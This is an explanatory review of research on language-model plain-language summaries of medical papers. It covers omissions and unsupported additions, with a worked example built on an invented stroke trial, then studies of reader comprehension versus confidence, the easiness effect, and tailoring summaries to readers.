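> We randomly assigned 2,000 adults aged 50 to 70 with hypertension and no previous stroke to drug X or placebo for two years. Stroke occurred in 10 participants receiving drug X and 20 receiving placebo (risk ratio 0.50, 95% CI 0.24 to 1.06). Syncope occurred in 30 participants receiving drug X and 10 receiving placebo. Drug X may reduce the risk of stroke in this population. Larger trials are needed.

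A short rewrite might read:

> Researchers compared a new pill with a dummy pill in people with high blood pressure who had never had a stroke. Over two years, half as many people had a stroke on the new pill. It may help to prevent strokes.

In this longer rewrite, insertions are in bold and substitutions in italics:

> **A stroke happens when a blood vessel in the brain bursts, and high blood pressure makes this more likely.** Researchers gave 2,000 people aged 50 to 70 with high blood pressure either a new pill, **which thins the blood**, or a dummy pill. Over two years, 10 people on the new pill had a stroke, compared with 20 on the dummy pill. *Some people on the new pill felt dizzy.* The pill *lowers* the risk of stroke.

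| Fact in the abstract | Short rewrite | Longer rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Missing | Missing |
| 2,000 people | Missing | Kept |
| Aged 50 to 70 | Missing | Kept |
| High blood pressure | Kept | Kept |
| No previous stroke | Kept | Missing |
| Comparison with placebo | Kept | Kept |
| Two years | Kept | Kept |
| 10 strokes against 20 | Only "half as many" | Kept |
| Interval from 0.24 to 1.06 | Missing | Missing |
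| Fainting in 30 people against 10 | Missing | "Felt dizzy", with no numbers |
| "May reduce" | Kept | "Lowers" |
| Larger trials needed | Missing | Missing |

Everything in the short rewrite is faithful to the abstract, but a patient who read it would not learn that the pill seems to make people faint. They also couldn't tell whether it prevents one or ten strokes per 100 people.

The longer rewrite keeps more of the numbers but contains several of the errors in Salvi and colleagues' list. Its definition of a stroke is incorrect, since most strokes come from a blocked vessel, not a burst one. "Thins the blood" is a hallucination, "felt dizzy" is an incorrect synonym for fainting, and "lowers" is a jump to a conclusion. Together, the stroke definition and the blood-thinning claim make the pill sound dangerous, because a blood thinner would make a burst vessel bleed more. The link between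 high blood pressure and stroke isn't in the abstract either, but it is true and helps the reader.

Devaraj and colleagues suggest thinking about such errors in terms of precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the summary that the source supports, and *recall* is the share of the source that the summary preserves. The abstract supports all six statements in the short rewrite, so the rewrite's precision is 100%. It preserves five of the abstract's 12 facts and half of another, so its recall is 46%. The longer rewrite contains 11 statements, six of them supported, so its precision is 55%. It preserves six of the 12 facts, so its recall is 50%.

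Every fact counts equally in these numbers. The short rewrite would have the same recall if it included the fainting and left out the two years. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) therefore counts an omission as an error only if the missing fact matters for the purpose of the summary. A patient deciding whether to take the pill needs to know about the fainting but probably doesn't need the word "randomly".

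### Why details go missing

The most obvious reason for omissions is length. In the prostate cancer study by Rinderknecht and colleagues, the journal wanted summaries of 120 to 150 words, which leaves little room for harms and limitations once the writer has explained why the research was done.

Reading-level targets could have a similar effect. Under the Flesch formula, adding ten words to every sentence lowers the score by about ten points, so a prompt for the highest possible score discourages qualifying phrases such as "who had never had a stroke". A writer can put the qualification in a separate sentence, but that uses up more of the word limit. However, Rinderknecht and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between their two prompts, only one of which set a reading level.

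These demands conflicted in *Large Language Model Simplification of Open Access Pediatric Strabismus Literature* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3, a freely available model, the full text of 85 papers about strabismus (misaligned eyes) in children. The prompt asked for a text of at most 800 words that readers at a middle-school level could follow and that kept every medically significant number. Reports on individual patients are full of measurements, and their summaries averaged 828 words, so the model often exceeded the limit. Review articles averaged about 4,200 words, but their summaries averaged only 717. Specialists marked down four summaries for omissions, all of them summaries of reviews.

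A model that receives only the abstract also can't report what the abstract omits, such as the one in ten participants who stopped coming to check-ups in the invented trial. In the most recent comparison, giving the model the whole paper appears to have made this problem worse.

In *Abstracts or full text?*, Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026) had two models summarize papers from the journal *eLife* and the PLOS journals, using either the abstract or the full text. *eLife* abstracts average 217 tokens, and the full papers average about 14,000. Summaries made from abstracts scored higher overall in every like-for-like comparison, and the models produced them several times faster.

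This is weak evidence that patients lose nothing when a model is given only the abstract. The overall score is an average of 11 automatic measures. Four measure similarity to a human-written lay summary, four are readability formulas and three estimate consistency with the source. None measures whether a summary includes harms or limitations, and a summary that omits them can still score well on similarity if the human summary omits them too. The consistency results were mixed. After extra training on *eLife* papers, one model scored 0.99 and 0.96 on two consistency measures with full text, compared with 0.67 and 0.71 with abstracts. On the third, it scored slightly higher with abstracts.

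Both models were also tiny, with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and may have struggled with long papers. Evgin and colleagues acknowledge this and also note that no clinician reviewed the summaries. They cite an earlier comparison in which a model about eight times as large did better with full text on several measures. It is unclear whether a leading model would report more harms and limitations given the whole paper.

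### Using questions to find what is missing

Lay readers cannot easily notice an omission, because they don't know what the paper contained. In *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this by turning each piece of lost information into a question a reader might ask, with an answer from the original paper.

In one study, GPT-4 simplified 104 abstracts of randomized trials. Annotators then compared each rewrite with its abstract, imagining a patient who might benefit from understanding the trial. Whenever something useful had disappeared or become vague, they marked the passage in the abstract, wrote a question that would make sense to someone who had read only the rewrite, and answered it in plain language.

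One trial tested an arm-cranking exercise with and without electrical stimulation of the leg muscles. The abstract reported better function of the lining of the main artery in the arm, but GPT-4 wrote that the treatment improved "arm function". A patient might take this to mean stronger arms. The annotator asked how the researchers had measured the effect, and the answer was by how far the artery widened.

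The annotators wrote 1,000 questions, or nearly ten per abstract. In 74% of cases, the rewrite kept the information but made it too vague, and in the other 26% it left the information out. Shortening can't explain much of this, since the rewrites averaged 271 tokens and the abstracts 312. About 42% of the questions concerned the methods and only 3.5% the conclusion. The most common type was about how the researchers had done something, and others were about specifics, such as what kind of hip surgery the patients were having or how many were in each group. When the rewrite left information out, it was more often a result or the reason for the study.

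Some of the 1,000 questions concern details that many patients would not miss, so the total is not a count of errors. The annotators were linguistics students and native English speakers, not patients. Two read each rewrite, and they agreed only moderately about which sentences had lost information. Trienes and colleagues also did not test whether the questions help readers understand a trial.

When GPT-4 did the annotators' task, about 92% of its questions were about information that the rewrite had dropped or left vague, and 94% of its answers were fully correct. But it found only about 32% of the losses the annotators had identified. A method that split the abstract into individual facts and compared each with the rewrite found 43%, but it produced 16.5 questions per abstract. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. Still, a patient who asks a chatbot what a summary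 left out could get accurate answers but not learn about the most important omission.

### Additions that help and additions that mislead

A good plain language summary usually contains things that the paper does not. Researchers don't explain what a placebo is when they write for other researchers, but a lay reader may need to know. In the *PERCS* collection, summaries for laypeople averaged 271 words and those for medical experts 166, although both came from the same abstracts. The prompt for lay summaries called for definitions and everyday examples, which add length. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* treats an addition as an error only when it falls outside the purpose of the text.

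Restatements are fairly simple to check because they can be compared directly with the source. *ReLay* (2026), a study of summaries tailored to individual readers, used one model to split each summary into separate claims and label each as a restatement or an explanation. A second model compared each restatement with the abstract and scored it 1 if the abstract fully supported it, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it did not. A summary's faithfulness is the average of these scores. The second model agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 91% of a sample of 77 claims.

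The short rewrite of the stroke trial would get a perfect score of 1 by this method. The longer rewrite contains eight restatements. If the model rated "felt dizzy" and "lowers" as partly supported, its score would be (6 + 2 × 0.5) / 8, or about 0.88. Neither the missing interval nor the wrong definition of a stroke would affect this score. The definition is an explanation, and the abstract contains nothing to compare it with.

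Someone checking an explanation has to know the medicine or look it up, so Salvi and colleagues, in their guidelines, ask the physicians to judge definitions, synonyms and background from their own expertise.

Definitions can also contain errors that are easy to overlook. One abstract in *PERCS* describes pregabalin as an epilepsy drug that doctors also use for some kinds of chronic pain, including fibromyalgia. GPT-4o began its lay summary by defining epilepsy drugs in general as "medicines used to treat seizures and chronic pain like fibromyalgia". This gives the whole class a use that the abstract mentions only for pregabalin. Salvi and colleagues present the summary as a good example that preserves the original meaning, and it mostly does. It also explains toxic effects on the nervous system as "feeling foggy or having trouble focusing", the kind of addition patients need.

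### What specialists found

In the prostate cancer study, two of Rinderknecht's co-authors rated summaries by ChatGPT-4 and by the papers' own authors on a five-point scale, without knowing the source of each. A score of 5 meant the summary was completely accurate and included all essential information, and 3 meant it had minor inaccuracies or omissions. At least one rater scored 25 of the 204 author-written summaries (12%) below 4, compared with four of ChatGPT-4's summaries with the simple prompt (2%) and two with the longer prompt (1%). None of ChatGPT-4's summaries scored below 3, and the team found no hallucinations.

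The raters compared each summary with the abstract and keywords, which may have put the authors at a disadvantage. An author could include a true detail from the results section, and the raters might have counted it as a departure from the abstract. With the longer prompt, 79% of ChatGPT-4's summaries were of "high quality", compared with 5% of the authors', but this gap mainly reflects readability and length rather than errors. To qualify, a summary also had to score at least 30 for reading ease and run to 120–150 words. About 77% of the authors' summaries failed on readability and 69% on length.

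In the strabismus study, two specialists compared each of DeepSeek-V3's summaries with the full paper. They rated 81 of the 85 as good, meaning they preserved all key concepts, data and conclusions without distorting or adding anything. The other four had minor omissions, and none had a critical omission, a misinterpretation or an unsupported addition. This is encouraging, especially because the model had to condense whole papers. However, Jiang and colleagues had no human-written summaries for comparison, and the specialists knew that a model had written every summary. With only 85 summaries, finding no serious errors is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

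It is also surprising that the specialists found no unsupported additions in 85 texts that had to explain technical terms in everyday language. They may not have counted correct definitions as unsupported additions, and most readers wouldn't either.

More detailed checks suggest that newer models omit far more than they invent. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' and experts' answers to specialists' questions about papers on microbes that may cause cancer. Across 75 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 68 omissions but no hallucinations or distortions, and GPT-5 had no hallucinations or distortions either. Among the answers in which smaller models added information, 2 of 64 from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 of 69 from GPT-5 Nano contained a hallucination or distortion. Some of GPT-5 Nano's errors were misreadings of the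 methods that changed its assessment of the strength of the evidence. In 51 of its answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro included correct information from the paper that the experts had left out. The answers were meant for experts, so these figures may not carry over to lay summaries.

Doctors can also be impressed by how clean generated text is. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers associated an "absence of errors and omissions" with summaries they suspected a model had written. One human mistake was to write "inhalation of 100%" without mentioning oxygen, while the model wrongly described its output as a systematic review. The reviewers also valued unreferenced judgements, such as a warning that it was too early to draw firm conclusions. A rule that a summary must contain only what the source supports would exclude that warning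 unless the paper included it.

How much specialists agree depends on what they are judging. Rinderknecht and colleagues' two raters agreed fairly well about accuracy, with a kappa of 0.68 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, experts who ranked 300 summaries of cancer research by relevance had a kappa of only 0.11. If specialists can't agree about which summary covers the most relevant points, a low rate of "important" omissions depends partly on which specialists judged them.

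### ChatGPT-4o against Cochrane's published summaries

The strongest evidence in favour of generated summaries comes from a blinded randomized trial, *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025). The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o the abstract of each of 18 recent Cochrane reviews of treatments, with a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance, and used its first answer without corrections. They put the generated and published summaries into the same format so that assessors could not tell them apart by layout.

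Thirteen people judged the 36 summaries. Eleven were laypeople recruited through the researchers' personal networks and social media, and two were members of a Cochrane editorial group who also co-authored the study. Each summary received two assessments from laypeople and two from the Cochrane members, so half the assessments came from co-authors. Everyone scored each summary from 1 to 10 on how well it informed them, how easy it was to read and whether its level of detail was right, and decided whether it was good enough to submit with the review. The Cochrane members also filled in a ten-item checklist.

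| Result | ChatGPT-4o | Published summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Information, median score | 9 | 8 |
| Readability, median score | 10 | 8 |
| Level of detail, median score | 9 | 8 |
| Good enough to submit | 64% | 36% |
| Describes the results well enough | 94% | 61% |
| Describes the limits of the evidence well enough | 64% | 36% |
| Uses everyday language without jargon | 75% | 61% |
| Flesch reading ease, median | 43 | 43 |

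The assessors correctly attributed a generated summary to ChatGPT-4o only 20% of the time, and guessed wrongly 57% of the time. This makes it less likely that the co-authors favoured the model, even unconsciously.

The result for the limits of the evidence is the most relevant to omissions. ChatGPT-4o did better than the published summaries on this item, which is a serious objection to the idea that human writers reliably keep the caveats that models drop. Its summaries still failed the item in more than a third of the checks. The source also helped, because Cochrane reviews already include an assessment of how good the evidence is. The abstract of an ordinary trial may contain much less about the trial's weaknesses.

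Ágústsdóttir and colleagues designed the study as a *non-inferiority* trial, which aims to show that a new method is not worse than the existing one by more than a preset limit, here one point out of ten. ChatGPT-4o scored higher on all three scales, which supports the claim that readers find its summaries at least as good. The evidence that they find them better is weaker, because the leads for information and detail were only one point each, and only the two-point lead for readability exceeds the limit.

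The trial also provides little evidence about accuracy. The questionnaire measured how well informed people felt, not what they had understood or whether it was true. The checklist covered the results and limitations but had no item for unsupported additions. A summary with a fluent but slightly wrong definition could therefore have received a 10 from a layperson and passed the checklist.

The comparison may also have favoured ChatGPT-4o because its prompt and the checklist both came from Cochrane's guidance. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues note that the human authors may not have followed it. For example, all the generated summaries had a suitably descriptive title, compared with 67% of the published ones. A fairer test would give human writers the same instructions, as the researchers suggest.

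Ágústsdóttir and colleagues cite two less favourable studies. In one, Claude's summaries of evidence reviews were less accurate, complete and nuanced than human ones. In the other, ChatGPT's summaries of Cochrane reviews were as readable as human ones but had inadequate content. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues think their longer prompt may explain why their own results were better. With their early prompts, ChatGPT-4o invented things, left things out and changed the meaning. They revised the prompts until this stopped, which most patients who paste an abstract into a chatbot will not do.

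## What readers understand and how sure they feel

Readers can feel well informed by a summary and still get its main result wrong. Researchers therefore distinguish *perceived understanding*, how well readers say they understood a text, from *measured comprehension*, how well they answer factual questions about it. The trial of ChatGPT-4o's Cochrane summaries measured only perceived understanding. In studies that tested comprehension, readers did better with generated text than with the original medical writing. They did no better with generated text than with plain language summaries written by people, and in one study they did worse.

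### How researchers test understanding

Researchers can easily measure perceived understanding by asking readers to rate, say from 1 to 5, how easy a text was or how much of it they understood. These ratings matter because people who find a text too hard will probably stop reading. But a reader could wrongly conclude from the summary of the invented stroke trial that the pill also prevents heart attacks, and still honestly give the summary a 5.

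To measure comprehension, researchers ask questions with right answers, usually multiple choice, or have readers write down what they remember. Scores can depend on which text the questions are based on. Suppose one question is which side effect was more common with the pill. The invented abstract reports fainting, the longer rewrite mentions dizziness and the shorter rewrite mentions no side effects. If the researchers wrote the question from the abstract, readers of either rewrite would tend to get it wrong. If they wrote it from the longer rewrite, its readers would get credit for learning the model's mistake, while readers of the shorter one could only guess.

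What a comprehension test measures also depends on whether readers can look back at the text. Readers who still have the text may search it for the answer, but otherwise the test partly measures memory.

### Similar ratings but lower scores for GPT-4

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, measured both kinds of understanding. They had GPT-4 write six summaries of each of 50 biomedical abstracts that already had a human-written plain language summary. One prompt set no priority, four each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), and one asked for all four.

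The readers were 150 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. None had medical training or graduate-level biology, though three quarters had at least a bachelor's degree. They read a summary and answered three multiple-choice questions about why the researchers did the study, how they did it and what they found. They also rated the summary, wrote down what they remembered once it was no longer shown, and finally compared it with the abstract.

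Readers rated GPT-4's summaries and the human ones similarly for simplicity, coherence, informativeness and faithfulness, but they answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human versions. Guo and colleagues show the size of this gap only in a bar chart and don't discuss whether it is large enough to matter to a patient. Readability formulas scored all of GPT-4's versions as easier than the human ones, even though readers understood the human ones better. Readers rated the summaries that GPT-4 was asked to make simple as the least simple of all.

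There is serious doubt about whether the questions were fair. Llama 3 wrote them, so that GPT-4 would not be testing its own work, and the researchers reviewed them. Readers got the same questions whichever summary they saw, but Guo and colleagues don't say which text Llama 3 worked from. If it used the human summary, that summary was bound to contain the answers, and GPT-4's versions might not. Using the abstract would have been fairer. The lower scores could therefore mean that GPT-4's summaries were harder to understand, or only that they covered different things.

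The quality of the responses is another concern. Guo and colleagues planned for five people to assess each of the 350 summaries, and they received 1,750 responses. They discarded 404 incomplete ones and used the other 1,346 to compare GPT-4 with the human writers, including responses from people who had failed a simple question about the summary's topic. For some other analyses, they also removed those responses and any from the fastest and slowest quarters of readers, which left 459, or 26% of the 1,750. They report similar overall patterns in this smaller set. But removing the slowest quarter may have excluded some of the most careful readers, since people who spent longer generally scored higher.

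The memory test did not clearly favour either GPT-4's summaries or the human ones. In their results, Guo and colleagues report slightly better recall with some of GPT-4's summaries, but the difference was not statistically significant. In their discussion, however, they credit the human summaries with better recall. They scored recall by counting the words a reader's answer shared with the summary, so a reader could score well by repeating its phrases without understanding them.

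Still, people who rated a summary more highly tended to answer slightly more questions correctly, and most automatic quality scores predicted comprehension less well than these ratings did. People who called themselves experts on the topic did worst on the questions. The study had excluded anyone with relevant training, so these people were probably either overconfident or not paying much attention.

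### Better scores than with the original text

Google researchers found that language-model rewrites clearly helped readers compared with the original text. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read original passages, rewrites by Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both. The 31 passages covered six subject areas, and five came from biomedical papers. No one was tested on a subject they had a background in.

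The researchers used models to refine the rewriting prompt over 824 cycles. One model rated how readable each rewrite was. Another split the original into separate claims and checked whether the rewrite had lost or distorted any of them, or added new ones. It counted an untrue addition twice as heavily as a missing claim. A third model then revised the prompt to improve the scores. For the experiment, researchers who had not seen the rewrites wrote two questions about each original passage, each with five possible answers.

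Across all subject areas, readers who could look back at the text answered 44.3% of questions correctly with the originals and 48.2% with the rewrites, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. For the biomedical passages, their gain was 14.6 points, with a confidence interval from 8.7 to 20.6. Scores fell by up to about 9 points when readers couldn't look back, but the overall gain from simplifying stayed at around 4 points.

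Scores were low even with the rewrites. A random guess among five answers is right a fifth of the time. If readers guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, a score of 48.2% would mean that they knew the answer to only about 35% of the questions, compared with 30% for readers of the originals. Guidroz and colleagues point out that paid survey participants have a reason to hurry, which probably lowered scores in every group. A patient with the disease might work harder to understand the original, and it is unclear how much a rewrite would then help.

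Readers of the rewrites were also more confident in their answers, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, and found the task easier, by 0.33 points. Confidence also rose significantly for literature and biology, where Guidroz and colleagues do not highlight a gain in accuracy. They conclude that greater confidence is a poor proxy for better comprehension.

The largest gain, 38 points, was on a question about combined pulmonary fibrosis and emphysema, a disease that scars the lungs and destroys their air sacs. The original described "unexpectedly preserved lung volumes" with impaired gas exchange. Gemini put this much more clearly, writing that the volume of the lungs "stays about the same, which is unusual" but that they cannot exchange gases properly. However, it also mistakenly changed "increasingly recognized", which means that doctors identify the disease more often, to "becoming more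 common". The question was about what happens to the lungs, so readers could answer it correctly and still believe that more people are getting the disease.

This is only one example, but it shows how a test with two questions per passage can miss errors. Some questions also had lower scores after simplification, and Guidroz and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was chance or distorted information. The three biomedical passages they print describe this lung disease, liver cells, and experiments on rats and mice. None reports the results of a trial in patients, so the printed questions don't show whether readers could judge the size of a benefit or the limits of the evidence.

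### Why the results differ

Guo and colleagues compared generated summaries with human ones, while Guidroz and colleagues compared rewrites with the technical originals. Both results could be right, because a generated text could be easier than a medical paper but harder than a good human summary.

The two systems also had different goals. Google Research's *Making complex text understandable* describes a system that tries to preserve all the detail, whereas a summary may drop some. A question written from the original should therefore be answerable from the rewrite. GPT-4 was shortening an abstract, so it had more chance to leave the answer out. Readers' ability to look back at the text probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because Guo and colleagues apparently left the summary on the screen during the multiple-choice questions, and Google's overall gain was about the same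 whether the text was visible or hidden.

A more recent trial, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026), complicates the case against generated summaries. It gave 453 adults either three summaries written with ChatGPT's help or Cochrane's published summaries of the same three reviews. On a ten-item comprehension questionnaire, readers of the ChatGPT-assisted summaries scored 88.9% on average and readers of the Cochrane summaries scored 89.0%. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about −2 to 2 percentage points, so any average difference on these questions is small. Readers trusted the two sets about equally and often couldn't tell who had written them, attributing 55% of the human summaries to AI.

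| | Guo and colleagues | Guidroz and colleagues | Devane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | GPT-4 summaries of 50 abstracts | Gemini rewrites of 31 passages, five of them biomedical | ChatGPT-assisted summaries of three Cochrane reviews, corrected by people |
| Alternative | Human-written summaries | The original passages | Cochrane's published summaries |
| Author of the questions | Llama 3, from an unspecified text | Researchers, from the originals | Not given in the abstract |
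| Perceived understanding | Similar ratings | Rewrites felt easier | Not among the listed outcomes |
| Measured comprehension | Better with the human versions | Better with the rewrites | Almost identical |

People checked ChatGPT's summaries and corrected errors in the numbers before Devane and colleagues' trial began. The result therefore supports using a model together with a human editor, but it is weak evidence about summaries that patients get directly from a chatbot. Scores were also near 90%, which left little room for one version to do better than the other. Harder questions or a larger set of reviews might have revealed a difference.

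### Feeling better informed without a test

Many studies measure only how well readers think they understand. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Korean with 1,000 adults who had some insomnia or smoked at least five cigarettes a day. Digital therapeutics are apps and other software that treat a medical condition, in this case insomnia or nicotine dependence. Half the participants read the manufacturer's explanation of the product, and half read a version simplified by GPT-4o and checked by three psychiatrists.

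Before and after reading, participants rated their understanding of the product on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Experiment | Version | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | GPT-4o's | 1.29 | 1.61 | +0.32 |
| Insomnia | Manufacturer's | 1.34 | 1.38 | +0.04 |
| Nicotine dependence | GPT-4o's | 1.30 | 1.55 | +0.25 |
| Nicotine dependence | Manufacturer's | 1.32 | 1.35 | +0.03 |

Participants also rated the simplified versions as easier, clearer and more comprehensible. But even after reading them, the average participant's rating was below the middle of the scale. Some of the improvement may have come from layout, because GPT-4o's versions had clearer paragraphs and highlighted key points, while the manufacturers' texts appeared as plain text.

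Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they included no factual questions, so their results show that people felt they understood more, but not whether they actually did. Product explanations also have less need than medical papers to convey uncertain results.

Getting information from a chatbot may affect how well people think they understand it. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote explanations and rated them. Before predicting, one group asked a customized ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had prepared. A second group read the same answers directly, and a third received no answers. The gap between students' predictions and their later ratings of their own explanations was largest in the ChatGPT group. Since the first two groups received identical wording, easier text can't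 explain the difference between them.

People may also trust a chatbot's answers more than they should. UC Irvine (2025) reports an experiment in which participants saw a language model's answers to questions from many school and professional subjects and judged how likely each was to be correct. They consistently overestimated the model's reliability. Readers may judge a summary of a medical paper differently from these quiz answers.

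### The easiness effect

Psychologists had already found a similar problem with simplified science, called the *easiness effect*. Lay readers tend to agree more with a scientific claim, and to trust their own judgment of it more, when the text is easy to understand. In two experiments reported in *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012), laypeople found easy scientific arguments more persuasive than difficult ones, were more confident in their own evaluation, and were less inclined to ask an expert for help with a decision.

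In one of these studies, readers saw arguments for claims about the causes of medical problems. The difficult version used many technical terms, which the easy version replaced with familiar words. The issue was equally complicated in both, so the easy version gave readers no better grounds for judging the claim.

A 2017 study by the same research group, *When science becomes too easy*, used real articles. According to Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, 73 German adults imagined that a friend with a health problem had asked them about a claim, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They then read an article about it, either from a source for medical professionals or from the popular press, without knowing where it had appeared. Participants found the claim more believable after reading either kind of article, but the increase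 was larger for popular articles. Readers of popular articles were also more confident and less likely to say they needed an expert. Real articles differ in more than difficulty, so the amount of detail or the choice of facts may have contributed to these results.

One common explanation is that readers may assume a topic is simple because the text is easy to read. Another is that easy reading may make a statement feel familiar, and people tend to accept familiar statements as true.

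Plain language summaries can have the same effect. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), 179 students watched animated versions of either scientific abstracts or plain language summaries of the same psychology studies. On a scale from 1 to 7, the plain versions scored higher for trustworthiness (5.16 against 4.56) and for viewers' confidence that they could evaluate the study (3.52 against 3.11), though that confidence was still below the scale's midpoint of 4. Viewers of the plain versions were not significantly more willing to make a decision without further information.

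Not every experiment finds the effect. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* reports no harm from avoiding jargon, and readers of the plainer text thought better of the author's integrity. *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, a study of 1,467 lay readers by Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, found that a scientific style increased trust more than easiness did. According to *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, an earlier experiment found that readers of plain language summaries were more interested in the full article than readers of abstracts, although they also felt more able to decide without an expert.

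Greater confidence can be justified. In Google's study, readers of biomedical passages answered more questions correctly, so they had some reason to feel surer. Scharrer and colleagues argue that understanding a passage doesn't qualify someone to judge whether it is true. A patient may understand that a pill halved strokes in one trial without knowing whether the trial was large enough or whether other trials found the same. The argument is convincing, but the easiness experiments mostly compare the confidence of two groups and don't establish how much confidence would have been justified.

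### When an easy text is wrong

A reader who trusts a summary more because it is clear may lose little if the summary is accurate. But if it is wrong, the clarity helps the reader take in the error, and the easiness effect makes them less likely to ask someone who could correct it.

Scharrer and colleagues (2022) came close to testing this in *Watch Out*. Forty-one people without medical training read short online texts that argued for invented health claims. Some texts were easy and others difficult, and some carried a warning that independent fact-checkers disputed the information. The warnings made readers more sceptical, but the easy texts were more persuasive than the difficult ones with or without a warning.

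Other attempts to remove the effect have had limited success. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) reviews earlier experiments in which telling readers that a topic was complex or controversial reduced the effect without eliminating it. Easy texts kept their advantage even when the source was obviously unreliable. In the animated-summary study, a 4.5-minute video explaining the easiness effect made no significant difference. So a standard notice that AI can make mistakes may make readers more cautious in general, but it probably won't cancel the advantage of a clear text. None of these experiments tested such a notice on a medical summary.

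The effect of easy wording can also depend on what readers already believe. The 2021 study included 43 students who firmly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Easy wording increased their agreement only with claims that fitted this belief. If the same is true in medicine, a clear but exaggerated summary would be most persuasive to patients who already believe the treatment works.

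Nobody seems to have tested what happens when lay readers get a clear but inaccurate summary of a real medical paper, which is the situation that matters most here. An experiment could give some readers that summary, others an accurate one and others the original abstract, then ask what the trial found, how sure they were and whether they would talk to a doctor before acting on what they had read. The questions would have to be based on the paper rather than the summary, or readers could score well by repeating the summary's mistakes.

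It would also need to include summaries that leave out something important. Warnings about false claims are of little use if every sentence in the summary is true but the fainting is missing. In Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, Scharrer's team suggest that simplified accounts may give readers "the impression of having already obtained a fairly complete picture". A reader with that impression has little reason to look for a side effect the summary never mentions.

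## Fitting the summary to the reader

Someone newly diagnosed with high blood pressure may need to know what a stroke is, while someone who has taken pills for 20 years may only want to know how a new one compares. A single plain language summary has to suit both, but a language model can write a separate version for each. In one study, people scored higher on a comprehension test with summaries that a model had tailored to them, although it is unclear whether the tailoring was the reason. Automatic checks in the same study found more unsupported statements in summaries based on a reader's profile.

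### What goes into the prompt

A person or program adapts a summary by adding information about the reader to the prompt. The stroke trial and the effects in the last column of this table are invented.

| Method | Added to the prompt | Possible effect on a summary of the stroke trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reading level | A school grade, such as "fifth grade" | "Fainting" instead of "syncope", and shorter sentences |
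| Type of reader | A description, such as "medical expert" | Keeps the confidence interval |
| Profile | The reader's age, education, health knowledge and interests | Explains risk to someone who finds numbers hard |
| Narrative profile | The same facts as a short first-person story | The same, perhaps in a more personal tone |
| Earlier questions | What the reader asked about this paper or others | Says more about fainting to someone who asked about side effects |

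Reading level is the easiest to specify. Researchers often check it with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses the same two quantities as the reading-ease score but gives an American school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text with 13 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores 6.

Models follow requests for a specific reading level only loosely. In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to answer common health questions at a score of 6. Ten of the 12 commercial models wrote more simply than that for every type of question, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote roughly two to three grades too high. The researchers also asked four freely available models for levels from 6 to 15. These models wrote harder text when asked to, but fell short of the target, especially at the higher levels. All the models tested date from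 2025 or earlier.

Training a model to write simply can make its answers less informative. Qiu and colleagues trained three small models to aim for a score of 6 and avoid medical terms. To measure how much information remained, they had GPT-4o mini answer multiple-choice questions using only the trained model's text. On requests for advice, the share of correct answers for LLaMA 3.1 8B fell from 73% with a prompt alone to 65% after training, but for Qwen2.5 7B it rose from 70% to 75%. Trained models that lost information tended to shorten lists. For example, one answer about cholesterol drugs kept statins but lumped the other types together.

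Length may be harder to control than reading level. *Taming CATS* (2026) found that models learned to adjust readability fairly well from examples of good simplifications. They had more trouble with length, because the simple and complex texts in the training data are usually about the same length.

Telling a model who the reader is changes the content of a summary as well as its wording. Salvi and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write for laypeople, pre-medical students, researchers from other fields and medical experts. One abstract describes 11 children with bacterial infections whose first blood test showed less than 1.0 mg/dL of C-reactive protein, a substance that usually rises during an infection. The summaries for experts and students both include this figure, and the one for students adds that it is low. The summary for laypeople replaces the figure with "surprisingly low". This is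 enough to follow the study, but a parent who wanted the figure would need one of the other versions.

### Newcomers and readers who know the topic

August, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Audience*, ran three online experiments, each with about 200 people, to find out who benefits from simpler text. They used ten papers that had been popular on Reddit's science forum, on subjects from public policy to nanotechnology. Each participant read summaries of three papers, one at each of three levels of difficulty. The hardest summaries used sentences from the paper itself. The two easier levels were written by a science writer in one experiment, by GPT-3 in another and by GPT-3.5 in the last. Both models are now obsolete, so the results are better evidence about readers than about what models can do.

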